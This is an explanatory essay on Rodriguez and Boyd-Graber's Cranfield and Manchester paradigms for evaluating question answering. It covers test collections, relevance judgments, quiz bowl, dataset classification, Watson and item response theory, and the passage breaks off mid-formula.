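# Pedro Rodriguez and Jordan Boyd-Graber on the Cranfield and Manchester paradigms of evaluation

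## The Cranfield paradigm: evaluation that serves users

Question answering (QA) is the research field that builds and tests systems that answer questions asked in ordinary language. A search engine that returns "Little Rock" when asked for the capital of Arkansas does question answering, and so does a chatbot. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone with a new system can test it on the same questions and compare its score with those of other systems.

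In their position paper *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering* (2021), Pedro Rodriguez and Jordan Boyd-Graber identify two common reasons researchers work on question answering. Some want to serve users, meaning people who want information they don't have. Others want to test and develop machine intelligence. Information scientists already called the first approach the Cranfield paradigm, after an English university, and Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber named the second the Manchester paradigm to match. Rodriguez was then at the University of Maryland and Facebook Reality Labs, and Boyd-Graber was at Maryland. They report no experiments of their own and base their argument on the history and practice of the field.

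### Cleverdon's tests

The Cranfield paradigm began in the library of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield, where Cyril Cleverdon was librarian. In the 1950s, librarians were arguing over how to index the technical reports that had piled up since the war. Some wanted classification schemes, others wanted subject headings, and the American Mortimer Taube wanted to index papers by single words, a system he called Uniterm. Cleverdon (1991) recalled in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages* that one side made extravagant claims, the other answered with absurd arguments, and nobody had firm data.

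His first large test, funded by the US National Science Foundation, compared four indexing schemes on 18,000 aeronautics papers and 1,200 questions. Each question came from one paper, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. The schemes succeeded in roughly 74 to 82 percent of searches, with Uniterm slightly ahead, and only about one failure in twenty had anything to do with the scheme. The crude design was meant to avoid the kind of dispute that had arisen in an earlier trial by other researchers, in which two groups searched their own indexes and then met to compare results. At the end of the second day, they were still arguing about what the first search question meant.

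For the second test, in the 1960s, Cleverdon wrote to about 200 researchers who had recently published papers. He asked each to state the problem their paper addressed as a question, and to grade the paper's references from 1 to 5 for relevance to that question. Those references made up a collection of 1,400 documents. Six students then spent three months checking the documents against 279 questions, and sent any that looked relevant to the person who had asked the question, who made the final judgment.

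The result surprised everyone, including Cleverdon. Of the 29 indexing methods, the best used single words from the documents, with at most some merging of synonyms or word forms. Plain single words scored 65.0 on his summary measure, compared with 61.8 for the best controlled vocabulary and 44.6 for an index of unmodified multi-word concepts. Search engines that look up documents by the words in them build on this finding.

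The collection outlived the dispute about indexes. Until then, as Boyd-Graber, in *The Cranfield Paradigm*, a chapter of his textbook on question answering, explains, anyone who adjusted a search system had to run a new and expensive study with users to find out whether the change had helped. With a test collection (documents, queries and a record of which documents are relevant to which query) the procedure is short:

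1. Gather documents, and queries that stand for what users want to know.
2. Have people judge which documents are relevant to each query, and record the judgments.
3. Run each system on all the queries and keep the list of documents it returns.
4. Check each list against the judgments, score it, average over the queries and rank the systems.

Nearly all the work is in gathering and judging, which a research community does only once. After that, scoring a new system takes almost no effort.

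### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that 10 documents in a collection are relevant to a query. A system returns 8 documents, of which 6 are relevant. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant documents that the system returned:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60$$

Researchers often combine the two into one number, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

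$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

The ordinary average would be about the same here (0.675), but it is misleading when precision and recall are far apart. A system that returned all 1,400 of Cleverdon's documents for this query would have perfect recall and a precision of 10/1,400, or about 0.007. The ordinary average of those is 0.50, which is too high for a useless system, while F1 is about 0.014.

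Improving precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa, so the right balance depends on who is searching. Boyd-Graber gives the example of a lawyer looking for incriminating evidence, who will read any number of irrelevant documents to avoid missing a relevant one. Someone who wants to know the capital of Arkansas, by contrast, needs only one good document. The general form of the F measure, which Sanderson (2010) sets out in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, includes a weight for adjusting this balance. F1 weights precision and recall equally.

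The choice can reverse a ranking. Cleverdon took figures from five centres that searched the medical database MEDLARS. The centre with the highest recall found 69 percent of the relevant citations at 41 percent precision, and the one with the lowest found 43 percent at 57 percent precision. He added a 20-cent penalty for every irrelevant citation to the cost of each centre's searches, and the high-recall centre was cheapest per relevant citation, at $1.42 against $2.13. He then supposed that users wanted only thirty relevant papers and penalised any beyond that number as well, which reversed the order of the five centres. He attached no meaning to the dollar amounts themselves, but the exercise is a good reason to distrust any score when nobody has described the users it is meant to serve.

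### The assumptions and their critics

A test collection is a heavily simplified model of people searching. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, lists the simplifications, and four of them matter most for question answering:

- Relevance is all or nothing, so every relevant document is as good as every other.
- Needs are static. Boyd-Graber's joke is that the answer to "who is the president of the United States" never changes, and Nixon is still in office.
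- The judgments are complete: somebody has checked every document against every query.
- One person's judgments stand for those of all users.

Cleverdon's own practice was less crude than this list, since he graded relevance on five levels. Yes-or-no judgments became the usual form. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) notes that standard measures such as recall rely on these judgments, which hide differences in how relevant documents are.

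Objections came early. Taube, whose Uniterm system had done well in the first Cranfield test, attacked the whole style of evaluation in *A Note on the Pseudo-Mathematics of Relevance* (1965). He complained that evaluators first acknowledged relevance as a user's subjective report, then put the same word into equations as if it named a measured quantity, which gave their work unwarranted mathematical authority. Cuadra and Katter (1967), in *Opening the Black Box of 'Relevance'*, warned that relevance judgments might be unreliable and sensitive to conditions that earlier studies had not controlled. Cuadra also pointed out that different users need different things, and that one user may run the same search twice for different reasons.

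Defenders of test collections accepted that judges disagree, but asked whether the disagreement changes which system scores best. Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton tested this in 1968 with 48 queries, 1,268 abstracts and two sets of judgments. According to Sanderson, their three versions of a search engine ranked in the same order whichever judgments they used. The judges had disagreed mostly about documents far down the lists, which have little effect on the scores. Cleverdon found that rankings were similarly stable in his own collection.

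Ellen Voorhees repeated the test on a larger scale at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since the early 1990s NIST has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups try their systems on shared collections. In her slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees reports that three independent sets of judgments for 48 TREC queries produced closely correlated rankings of systems.

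This answers Cuadra's worry about unreliable judges fairly well. Voorhees concedes to Taube that the absolute score means nothing and that only comparisons on the same collection count. Neither experiment addresses a further difficulty, that a document can be on the right topic and still be no use to the person who asked. Judges who all look for the right topic will agree on a ranking whether or not topic is what users care about. As evidence that users do care about it, Voorhees points to methods that won in the laboratory and went on to improve working search engines. Voorhees (2019), in *The Evolution of Cranfield*, credits the paradigm's success largely to its limitations, because a task this abstract takes few resources to run and applies widely.

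### Whether the assumptions still hold

Most of that evidence came from older collections, whose queries carried long descriptions of what the user wanted. Modern collections often give judges only the query. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) therefore had eight retrieval researchers re-judge a much-used collection from 2019, with two judging each query. Agreement was very low, with an overlap of 0.15 between sets of judgments, compared with 0.36 in Voorhees's study. The rankings of systems nevertheless correlated at 0.897 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and -1 the reverse. Ties aside, about 95 of every 100 pairs of systems kept their order, so the old defence still holds on average.

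It holds less well among the top-ranked systems, where researchers most want it. Some of the strongest systems dropped sharply under the new judgments, which suggests that years of tuning had fitted them to the opinions of the original judges. Parry and colleagues also scored the human judges as if they were search systems, and put a reasonable upper limit at about 0.81 (on a measure that runs to 1 and gives more credit for placing the best documents first). The leading systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. When scores are this close to the limit, a collection can hardly show that a new system is better, and Parry and colleagues conclude that test collections can expire.

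Completeness has been harder to maintain. Cleverdon's 1,400 documents were few enough to check in full, but TREC's collections are far too large for that, so TREC uses pooling. Judges read only the documents that the participating systems rank highest, and everything else counts as irrelevant. Pooling works when good systems find mostly the same documents. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, in *Too many Relevants*, describe how it failed on the far larger collection of a 2021 TREC track, where most queries had too many relevant documents for the judging budget. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, add that newer systems often return documents that no judge has seen. Systems that write their own answers are even harder to evaluate this way, because they may word a good answer in any number of ways, and changing one word can spoil it.

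One option is to have a language model do the judging, as Microsoft does for its search engine Bing. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites results in which the ranking of systems changed little after such a switch, with tau at 0.8 or above. It also cites an argument that models still miss distinctions that human judges make. Soboroff objects on principle, because a system can't score higher than the answer key. If a model writes the key, a better system loses marks wherever it departs from the model. Human keys impose a limit too (the 0.81 above is an estimate of one), but that limit is human performance, which search engines were originally meant to match.

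Evaluation can also become circular when a system uses the same tool that judges it, and Dietz and colleagues measured the effect. They took systems submitted to a 2024 TREC track and re-sorted their results with Umbrela, which uses a language model to judge relevance. By human judgment the results improved. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, twelve systems scored above 0.95, compared with only 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels. Umbrela and the human judges disagreed about the order of 18 percent of system pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Disagreement among people did much less harm to the rankings. The corresponding figure for Parry's human judges would be about 5 percent, though on a different collection.

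### From documents to answers

Once retrieval systems could find documents for short queries reasonably well, researchers began to want systems that returned the answer itself. NIST ran a question answering (QA) track at TREC from 1999 to 2007. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber treat this as a natural step, because a user who asks for the capital of Arkansas wants the name of the city rather than a document. They write that under the Cranfield paradigm, a good QA system should answer the questions that users ask.

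Scoring did get harder, because a correct answer can be worded in more than one way. A program can check a document by looking up its identifier in the list of relevant ones. But "Little Rock" and "Little Rock, Arkansas" are both right, so a program that relies on a list of answers accepted from last year's systems may mark a correct new answer wrong.

Two later datasets, Microsoft's MS MARCO (2016) and Google's Natural Questions (2019), start from questions that people had really typed into a search engine, with answers added afterwards, so nobody had to imagine what users want to know. But the other assumptions remained. MS MARCO has a single judged passage per query, as Soboroff notes, so a system that finds a different but equally good passage gets no credit. Boyd-Graber observes that such data over-represents rich people in Western countries, who have also spent decades learning to phrase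 questions in ways that search engines can handle. He also complains that people who build QA systems often never have users try them, which he doubts Cleverdon would have wanted.

Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber claim that a large share of QA research aims to serve users, and that most of it does not say so. Their appendix sorts 56 datasets by main motive and places 19 under Cranfield, nine of them from the TREC tracks. A third is a large share by most standards, although a count of datasets is a poor guide to how much research uses each one. They don't count the papers that state a purpose, so their second claim rests on their knowledge of the field. Voorhees (2002), in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, defines the Cranfield paradigm by its method, comparing systems through experiments on test collections. That method is now so ordinary that few authors would think to justify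 it, which makes the second claim plausible. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber instead define the paradigm by its purpose. A researcher can adopt the method without the purpose, since a fixed set of exam questions or trivia is just as easy to reuse and score, even if no user ever wanted the answers.

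## The Manchester paradigm: evaluation that tests the answerer

Teachers, examiners and quiz hosts also ask questions when they already know the answers. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber call research that asks machines such questions the Manchester paradigm. The research aims either to improve machines' understanding of the world or to find out how human-like their abilities are. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber justify the name by linking the city of Manchester to three reasons for asking: to teach, to compare and to probe.

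### Three reasons to ask

The link to teaching is the Sphinx, the symbol of the British Army's Manchester Regiment. In Greek myth the Sphinx asked travellers what goes on four legs, then two, then three. Oedipus answered that it was a human, who crawls, then walks, then leans on a cane. His answer proved his intelligence and, in Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber's reading, gave him a tool for uncovering his own past. They quote the classicist Dana Burgess, who told students that they could use Google to find the capital of Arkansas but not to find out who they are. Teachers who use the Socratic method ask questions to lead students to understanding, and Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber hope researchers can do the same for computers. The link to teaching is the loosest of the three, because developers also train systems on questions from search engines.

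Manchester's link to comparing answerers is *University Challenge*, a television quiz for university teams, made at the city's Granada Studios. Its host knew the answers and wanted to find out which team was smarter. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Granada copied the format from the American show *College Bowl*, at first without permission. *College Bowl* also gave rise to quiz bowl, the American team contest that Boyd-Graber has long used in his research. Quiz bowl is a leading example of the paradigm but did not give it its name.

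Manchester is linked to probing because Alan Turing was at the university there when he published his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Turing proposed a test instead of a definition of intelligence. An interrogator questions a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't tell which is which. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber also leave intelligence undefined, and suggest that the best way to test and refine any definition is a series of increasingly difficult question-answering challenges.

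The paradigms differ most sharply in what the questioner knows. A Cranfield user knows less than the system, while a Manchester questioner knows more and acts as teacher or examiner. This affects what should happen after a bad question or a vague answer. A Cranfield user who asks when Raphael painted the Mona Lisa needs to hear that Leonardo painted it. As a Manchester example, Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber imagine a system that answers "Bush" when asked who appointed Antonin Scalia to the US Supreme Court. They write that the examiner should ask it to be more specific, and that the system would ideally reply "George W. Bush". Ronald Reagan actually appointed Scalia, so an examiner who made the same mistake would mark the right answer wrong.

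The contrast fits quizzes and exams better than it fits Turing's game, where the interrogator needn't know the answers. In all these cases, though, the questioner wants to learn about the answerer, whereas someone asking a question in the Cranfield paradigm wants to learn about the world.

### Quiz bowl as a measuring instrument

In quiz bowl, a moderator reads out a question several sentences long, and players may interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. The questions are pyramidal, which means that the clues run from obscure to easy. One example from Rodriguez and colleagues asks for the name of an opera:

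| Clue, in order | What a player who answers here has recognised |
|---|---|
| At the premiere, the librettist played a character whose dying wish is for wine | Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the words and played Papageno |
| That character has to ring bells to summon his love | Papageno's magic bells |
| A man who falsely claims to have killed a serpent gets a padlock on his mouth | An early scene |
| Tamino must pass tests to rescue the heroine from Sarastro | The main plot and characters |
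| Mozart named the opera after an enchanted woodwind instrument | The title, *The Magic Flute* |

Each clue is supposed to point to only one answer, so a player who knows enough can stop the moderator after the first sentence. The early clues are hard partly because they name nobody, so the listener has to work out who "the librettist" and "that character" are. Even Rodriguez and colleagues mistake the liar with the padlock for Tamino, when he is Papageno again.

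Suppose that one player answers after the first clue, another after the fourth and a third at the very end. An ordinary test would give all three the same mark, although the first plainly knows more about the opera than the third. The moment of interruption preserves that difference. Information theory puts a limit on how much is lost. A right-or-wrong mark has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. Five stopping points and a failure make six outcomes, which can carry up to $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits. The loss is larger on easy questions, and quiz bowl writers want nearly everyone to get the answer eventually. If 95 percent of players do, the right-or-wrong mark carries only

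$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

The order of the clues matters as much as the right to interrupt. If the clue about the enchanted instrument came first, knowing about Schikaneder would be no advantage. On the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, players must wait until the host finishes reading, so those who know the answer compete on reflexes.

Interrupting early is also a gamble. Under the usual American rules, a correct answer earns 10 points. A wrong one costs 5, and the opponent can then listen to the rest of the question and take 10. A player who is right with probability $p$ therefore comes out ahead on average, compared with a question on which nobody scores, if

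$$10p > 15(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.6.$$

The real decision also depends on how soon the opponent is likely to answer. Either way, good players need calibration, meaning their confidence should match how often they are right.

Rodriguez and colleagues collected 119,247 tournament questions containing more than 650,000 sentences. They also gathered 3.9 million records of people playing online, which show the word at which each player interrupted and what the player answered. The average player interrupted after hearing 65 percent of the question and was right about 60 percent of the time. With these records, researchers can replay a question and see whether a machine would have beaten a particular person to the answer. Many benchmarks represent human ability with a single crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks online), which hides how much people differ.

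Timing matters because a single score at the end of each question would have hidden the early lead of a model built on the neural network BERT. After the first sentence, the model answered 9.3 percent of the test questions correctly, against 6.2 percent for a keyword search system, though neither did well on the hard clues. By the end of the question, the keyword system was ahead, with 54.5 percent against 47.0.

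An early answer is less reliable evidence of knowledge from a machine than from a human player. All the models answered one question about Mughal emperors after its first sentence because a training question had nearly the same wording. Human players study old questions too, but a machine can match wording against the whole archive. The questions also lean towards American and European history and literature, so a high score partly reflects familiarity with those subjects.

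Hector Levesque and his colleagues wrote the Winograd schemas for computers, unlike quiz bowl questions, which are written for people. One schema describes a trophy that won't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and asks what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Almost anyone can answer both versions, so the schemas can't rank people. They are meant to identify machines that lack an ability people share. In Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber's view, a machine that fails them hasn't shown intelligence, or at least not the human kind. Passing is weaker evidence, since a machine might find the answer without understanding trophies.

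### Sorting real datasets

Of the 56 datasets in Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber's appendix, 37 fall under the Manchester paradigm, and only six of those are trivia collections. Most of the others test whether a machine understands a text, knows some science, or has common sense.

Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber use different kinds of reasons to label individual datasets. They call ELI5, a set of questions from Reddit, Cranfield because real users asked the questions. They call SQuAD Manchester because it tests understanding of a paragraph. The first reason is about where the questions came from and the second is about what the dataset is for, and these don't always lead to the same label.

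They do agree for SQuAD. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes how crowdworkers read a Wikipedia paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers. The instructions encouraged hard questions, and the aim was to advance machine reading comprehension. The crowdworkers already knew the answers and did not need them. SQuAD therefore fits the Manchester paradigm, although Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber complain that its questions lack the care that good trivia writers take.

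NewsQA is harder to classify. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber label it Cranfield, and it does have a Cranfield aim, since Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) wanted questions that reflect real curiosity. They showed the questioners only the headline and summary points of a CNN article, and had other workers look for the answers in the full text. For 9.5 percent of the questions, the workers agreed that the article contained no answer, as one might expect when the questioners hadn't read it. But Trischler and colleagues also compare their work to reading tests for students, and say they want questions that require something like reasoning. To see how good a test NewsQA is compared with SQuAD, they labelled 1,000 questions from each dataset. By their count, 33.9 percent of the NewsQA questions required inference or combining several sentences, compared with 20.5 percent for SQuAD.

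CoQA has the opposite problem. Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018), in *CoQA*, want machines to help people gather information through conversation, so their aim is Cranfield's. Yet both partners in each of their 8,000 conversations could see the passage they were discussing. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, a survey of the field, conclude that the questions are therefore not information-seeking. *An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering* (2019) suggests that QuAC, a similar dataset whose questioners couldn't see the text, may be closer to practical use than CoQA, because real users ask questions when they are not reading the passage.

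| Dataset | Could the questioner see the text with the answer? | Main stated aim | Label in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Yes | Advance reading comprehension | Manchester |
| NewsQA | No | Require reasoning, reflect curiosity | Cranfield |
| CoQA | Yes | Help people gather information | Cranfield |

Crowdworkers wrote the questions in SQuAD, NewsQA and CoQA, so who asked the questions can't decide which paradigm a dataset belongs to. Classifying the datasets by what the questioner knew gives the right label for SQuAD and NewsQA but the wrong one for CoQA. Classifying them by purpose works for SQuAD and CoQA but leaves NewsQA in doubt.

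Purpose is still the best criterion for classifying a dataset, since Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber define the paradigms by why researchers do the work. By that criterion, NewsQA belongs under Manchester, or at least under both. What the questioner knew is then a useful check on whether the questions suit the purpose. The makers of CoQA wanted to help people who need information, but collected questions from people who had it in front of them. A good score on CoQA is therefore rather weak evidence that a system would help its intended users. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber argue that the creators of a dataset should state its purpose so that later analysts don't have to work it out, which their own appendix shows can be hard.

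### Other ways to divide the field

Rogers and colleagues think the most fundamental distinction among these datasets is the intention behind their questions. People ask information-seeking questions because they want the answer, and probing questions to test another person or a machine. This distinction is close to the one between Cranfield and Manchester, and Rogers and colleagues cite Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber on the two groups of researchers having different programmes. But Rogers and colleagues classify questions rather than reasons for research, as Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber do.

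The difference matters because the same question can serve either purpose. Someone applying to university could ask "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?", but the question is in SQuAD. Rogers and colleagues admit that the boundary is often blurry. CoQA doesn't fit the rule that one side knows more. They list it as a case of equal knowledge because both partners see the same passage.

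The survey *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021) describes how the questions in reading tests were produced. It discusses trivia collections and search engine queries together because both consist of questions that already existed. This helps someone who wants to build a dataset cheaply, but it groups TriviaQA with Natural Questions, two datasets that Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber place in opposite paradigms.

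In *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) give three reasons to pose a task as questions: to meet people's need for information, to probe a system's understanding, and to transfer what a model has learned from one task to another. The first two correspond to Cranfield and Manchester. As an example of transfer, they describe researchers who rewrote relations between people, places and things as questions, so that a model trained on SQuAD could extract those relations from text.

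Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber leave out transfer because it depends on the model. That seems reasonable in a paper about evaluation. No user wants the answers to the rewritten questions, and the score measures how well the model extracts relations.

Gardner and colleagues also offer a test for whether a dataset really involves question answering. If a number could replace each question without changing the task, the task doesn't require understanding the question. By this test they would call WikiReading, one of the 37 Manchester datasets, "slot filling", because a system only has to find a standard set of facts on each Wikipedia page. WikiReading may still be a fair test of reading, but it hardly tests whether a machine understands questions.

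### Two current benchmarks

The same criteria are easy to apply to a newer benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI, a research group, describes it as 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The experts knew the answers to their questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they released it to give researchers and policymakers a clear picture of what models can do. Policymakers would be using the scores for this purpose rather than the models themselves.

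Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, reports that they removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. That makes sense for an exam, but people often ask search engines such questions, so a Cranfield collection would keep them.

Unlike a quiz bowl question, an exam question of this kind has no easier clues for a model that misses the hard one. When nearly every model fails nearly every question, the exam is a poor measure of which model is better. The exam can also become too easy. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, Phan and colleagues built it because models were already scoring above 90 percent on popular older tests. They found that the best models did badly on the new exam when it came out, but scores have risen since. If scores keep rising, Rodriguez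 and Boyd-Graber's series of increasingly difficult challenges will need another one.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, is harder to classify. It sets programming tasks, so it is question answering only in a loose sense. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) presented the first version as a measure of whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code into the project. Version 2.0 has the same standard, which is a Cranfield one because the model succeeds by satisfying someone who would have to maintain the code.

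The method resembles Cranfield's too. Epoch AI's page on the version in between, *FrontierCode 1.1*, explains that the tasks are real issues from open-source projects. Hidden tests and a marking guide written by maintainers stand in for the maintainer's decision, much as recorded relevance judgments stand in for a user's opinion of a document. But one of the two sets of results in version 1.1 covers only the 100 hardest tasks. An examiner would choose tasks that way, while a benchmark meant to represent users would include issues in proportion to how often they come up. A high score on the hard set is good evidence that maintainers would accept a model's work on difficult problems, but weaker evidence of how much time the model would save them in an ordinary week.

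## What the choice of goal changes in a benchmark

Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber don't claim that the two paradigms need different technology. The usual QA system of 2021 handled search queries and quiz questions in the same way, by looking for relevant passages and then copying or composing an answer from them. A researcher who doesn't care where the questions come from can therefore improve systems for both purposes. Both paradigms also rely on experts and crowdworkers to prepare data, and robustness matters in both. For example, someone who mistypes a search still wants an answer, and people cope well with bad spelling, so a machine that can't is both less useful and less human-like.

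Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber also reject "firewalling" the paradigms from each other. Work for users can show which abilities are most helpful, and Manchester tasks can then help to develop them. Although the paradigms have much in common, whoever builds a benchmark still has to choose between their goals, because questions and scoring that suit one goal can be bad for the other.

### Adversarial questions

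Some researchers write adversarial questions, meant to be hard for machines but ideally no harder for people. Others alter ordinary questions in ways no user would, or test one concept with several slightly different questions. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber accept that solving such problems may eventually improve products, but in the short term it does little for users, who rarely ask such questions. They expect researchers in the Cranfield tradition to ignore datasets that are too artificial.

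This was easier to say in 2021. Public AI systems now have many users who try to trick them, some for fun and some to get around safeguards, and a company that tests only sincere questions won't know how its product responds to them. But a narrower version of the argument still holds. A Cranfield evaluation should include what users really do, roughly as often as they do it and with extra weight where a failure would cause harm. A Manchester researcher can use even a trick that no user would think of, as long as it reveals something about the machine.

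Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from four decades and found the same choice under debate. Randomly chosen test data can make systems look better than they will perform in use, while adversarial data exposes weaknesses that typical inputs may never trigger. They conclude that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

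### Watson after *Jeopardy!*

IBM's Watson is the main cautionary tale in the paper. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber trace it to a system that IBM entered in TREC. In a *Jeopardy!* match broadcast in February 2011, Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful contestants, by $77,147 to $24,000 and $21,600, according to The Daily Beast's *Ken Jennings* (2011). IBM tried to build a business on the technology, but by 2021 the press was reporting that IBM might spin off its Watson health unit. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber suggest that one difficulty may have been the change of paradigm, because Watson had won at a Manchester task and then had to satisfy customers.

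The paper offers no evidence for its explanation of Watson's commercial failure beyond the sequence of events, and such a failure can have many causes. Carroll (2026), in *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, blames cost and poor scalability for Watson's retirement from trivia, and an expensive system is hard to sell however its developers tested it. IBM also had earlier experience with the Cranfield paradigm. NIST quotes the company's conclusion that taking part in TREC had helped improve its products and services.

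So the story better supports the more modest claim that the victory gave customers little reason to expect a useful product. It does little to explain why the business struggled. A *Jeopardy!* contestant can stay silent when unsure, and every clue has a short answer that the show's writers already know, whereas a customer with a real problem may need an answer that nobody has written down.

### Shortcuts in SQuAD

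Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber count SQuAD as a Manchester test, but a careless one. The crowdworkers who wrote its questions had an incentive to write quickly and had just read the paragraph they were asking about, so they tended to leave exploitable clues. If a question repeats the words of a sentence, for example, a system can find that sentence and pick out the nearest name or date without understanding the question or the sentence. Levesque designed his Winograd schemas to rule out such "cheap tricks".

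Careful writing doesn't always remove shortcuts, though. MIT Technology Review pointed out that Watson could do well in the *Jeopardy!* category "Beatles People" just by matching song lyrics. Rodriguez reports in his dissertation, *Evaluating Machine Intelligence with Question Answering* (2021), that his group's quiz bowl systems beat accomplished players but relied too much on brittle pattern matching. When Sen and Saffari tested models trained on five popular QA datasets, no dataset was robust in all their experiments, which included unfamiliar kinds of examples and variations in the questions.

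The likely reason is that trivia writers write for human players. Few people know every Beatles lyric by heart, so a clue that quotes one can be a decent test of a person but a poor test of a machine. Manchester questions also need to be written to be hard for machines, as Levesque's were, and Boyd-Graber's group had already tried having trivia writers do this.

SQuAD was also better at separating strong models from weak ones than the complaint suggests. Clara Vania and colleagues, in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021), analysed the answers of 18 models on 29 datasets and found that the format of SQuAD 2.0, in which a system selects its answer from a passage, did this well. If the stronger models are also better at exploiting the shortcuts, the ranking can be right even though the scores exaggerate how much any of the models understands.

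### How many questions a test needs

Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber's remaining argument is about efficiency. The world accepted Watson as smarter than Jennings and Rutter after only 122 answers, they write, because quiz shows are designed to discriminate between players. Test sets in the Cranfield tradition have thousands of questions, and even that may be too few because, as Rodriguez explains, a question can't distinguish two systems if both get it right or both get it wrong.

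Item response theory (IRT), a statistical model from educational testing, makes this precise. Each answerer has a skill $\theta$, and each question has a difficulty $\beta$ and a discrimination $\gamma$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\gamma(\theta-\beta))}$$

An answerer whose skill equals the difficulty has an even chance of being right. The larger $\gamma$ is, the more sharply that chance rises with skill. Suppose that one answerer has skill 1, another has skill 0, and every question has $\gamma = 2$:

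| Difficulty $\beta$ | Stronger answerer is right | Weaker answerer is right | Questions needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| -3 (easy) | 0.9997 | 0.9975 | about 2,450 |
| 0.5 (medium) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 8 |
| 4 (hard) | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | about 2,450 |

The last column uses the rough standard that the expected gap between the two scores should be twice its standard error. The easy questions are so inefficient because the two answerers get different marks on only about one in 360 of them. Very hard questions are just as inefficient. In principle, then, 122 well-chosen questions can distinguish the two answerers better than several thousand badly chosen ones.

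The Watson match is a poor example of this. Jennings explains that most *Jeopardy!* contestants know most of the answers, so the winner is often the one with the best timing on the buzzer. He considered the match fair, but thought Watson was not yet good enough to beat top human players without its advantage on the buzzer. The match, two games of 61 clues each, therefore measured reflexes along with knowledge.

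Luck and betting mattered too. IBM's researchers acknowledged that if Jennings had found one more Daily Double, a clue on which a player can stake winnings, the match might not have been decided until the final question. In McKinsey's *Changing the game*, a former two-time champion recalls beating Watson in all three of his practice matches, though he faced an earlier version, which probably explains part of his success.

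The best reply is that these are faults of *Jeopardy!* and that quiz bowl, where players can interrupt, avoids some of them. In 2015 Jennings lost a quiz bowl demonstration match to a system from Boyd-Graber's group, and Carroll quotes him as saying that the system was faster than him and also knew more.

A harder problem for the comparison is that the number of questions also depends on how close the competitors are. For a system that answers 80 percent of questions correctly, the usual 95 percent margin of error on $n$ questions is

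$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}.$$

With 122 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 6,100 questions. Watson won more than three times as much money as either opponent, but the top systems on a benchmark may be only a point apart. Well-chosen questions reduce the number needed, but answerers with similar skills still take many to tell apart. If the skills in the table were 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 1 and 0, it would take about 800 medium questions instead of 8. Small tests also tend to exaggerate the differences they do show, as Dhar and colleagues note.

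### The SQuAD leaderboard study

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021), applied IRT to the leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. Their data recorded whether each of 161 systems answered each of 11,873 questions correctly. Of these roughly 1.9 million results, 80.4 percent were correct. When they hid a tenth of the results, IRT predicted the hidden ones better than a standard regression model did, even one that used the words of the questions.

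Rodriguez and colleagues then asked whether IRT ranks systems more reliably than accuracy does. They drew two separate samples of questions, ranked the systems on each, and checked how well the two rankings agreed. Rankings by IRT skill agreed better than rankings by accuracy, especially when the samples were small. They call the improvement modest, and it disappears with enough questions. For the 115 systems also scored on SQuAD's separate test set, rankings on the two full sets had a Kendall correlation of 0.953 for accuracy and 0.950 for IRT.

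IRT was more useful for choosing questions. For a given answerer, the information in a question is

$$I = \gamma^2 p(1-p),$$

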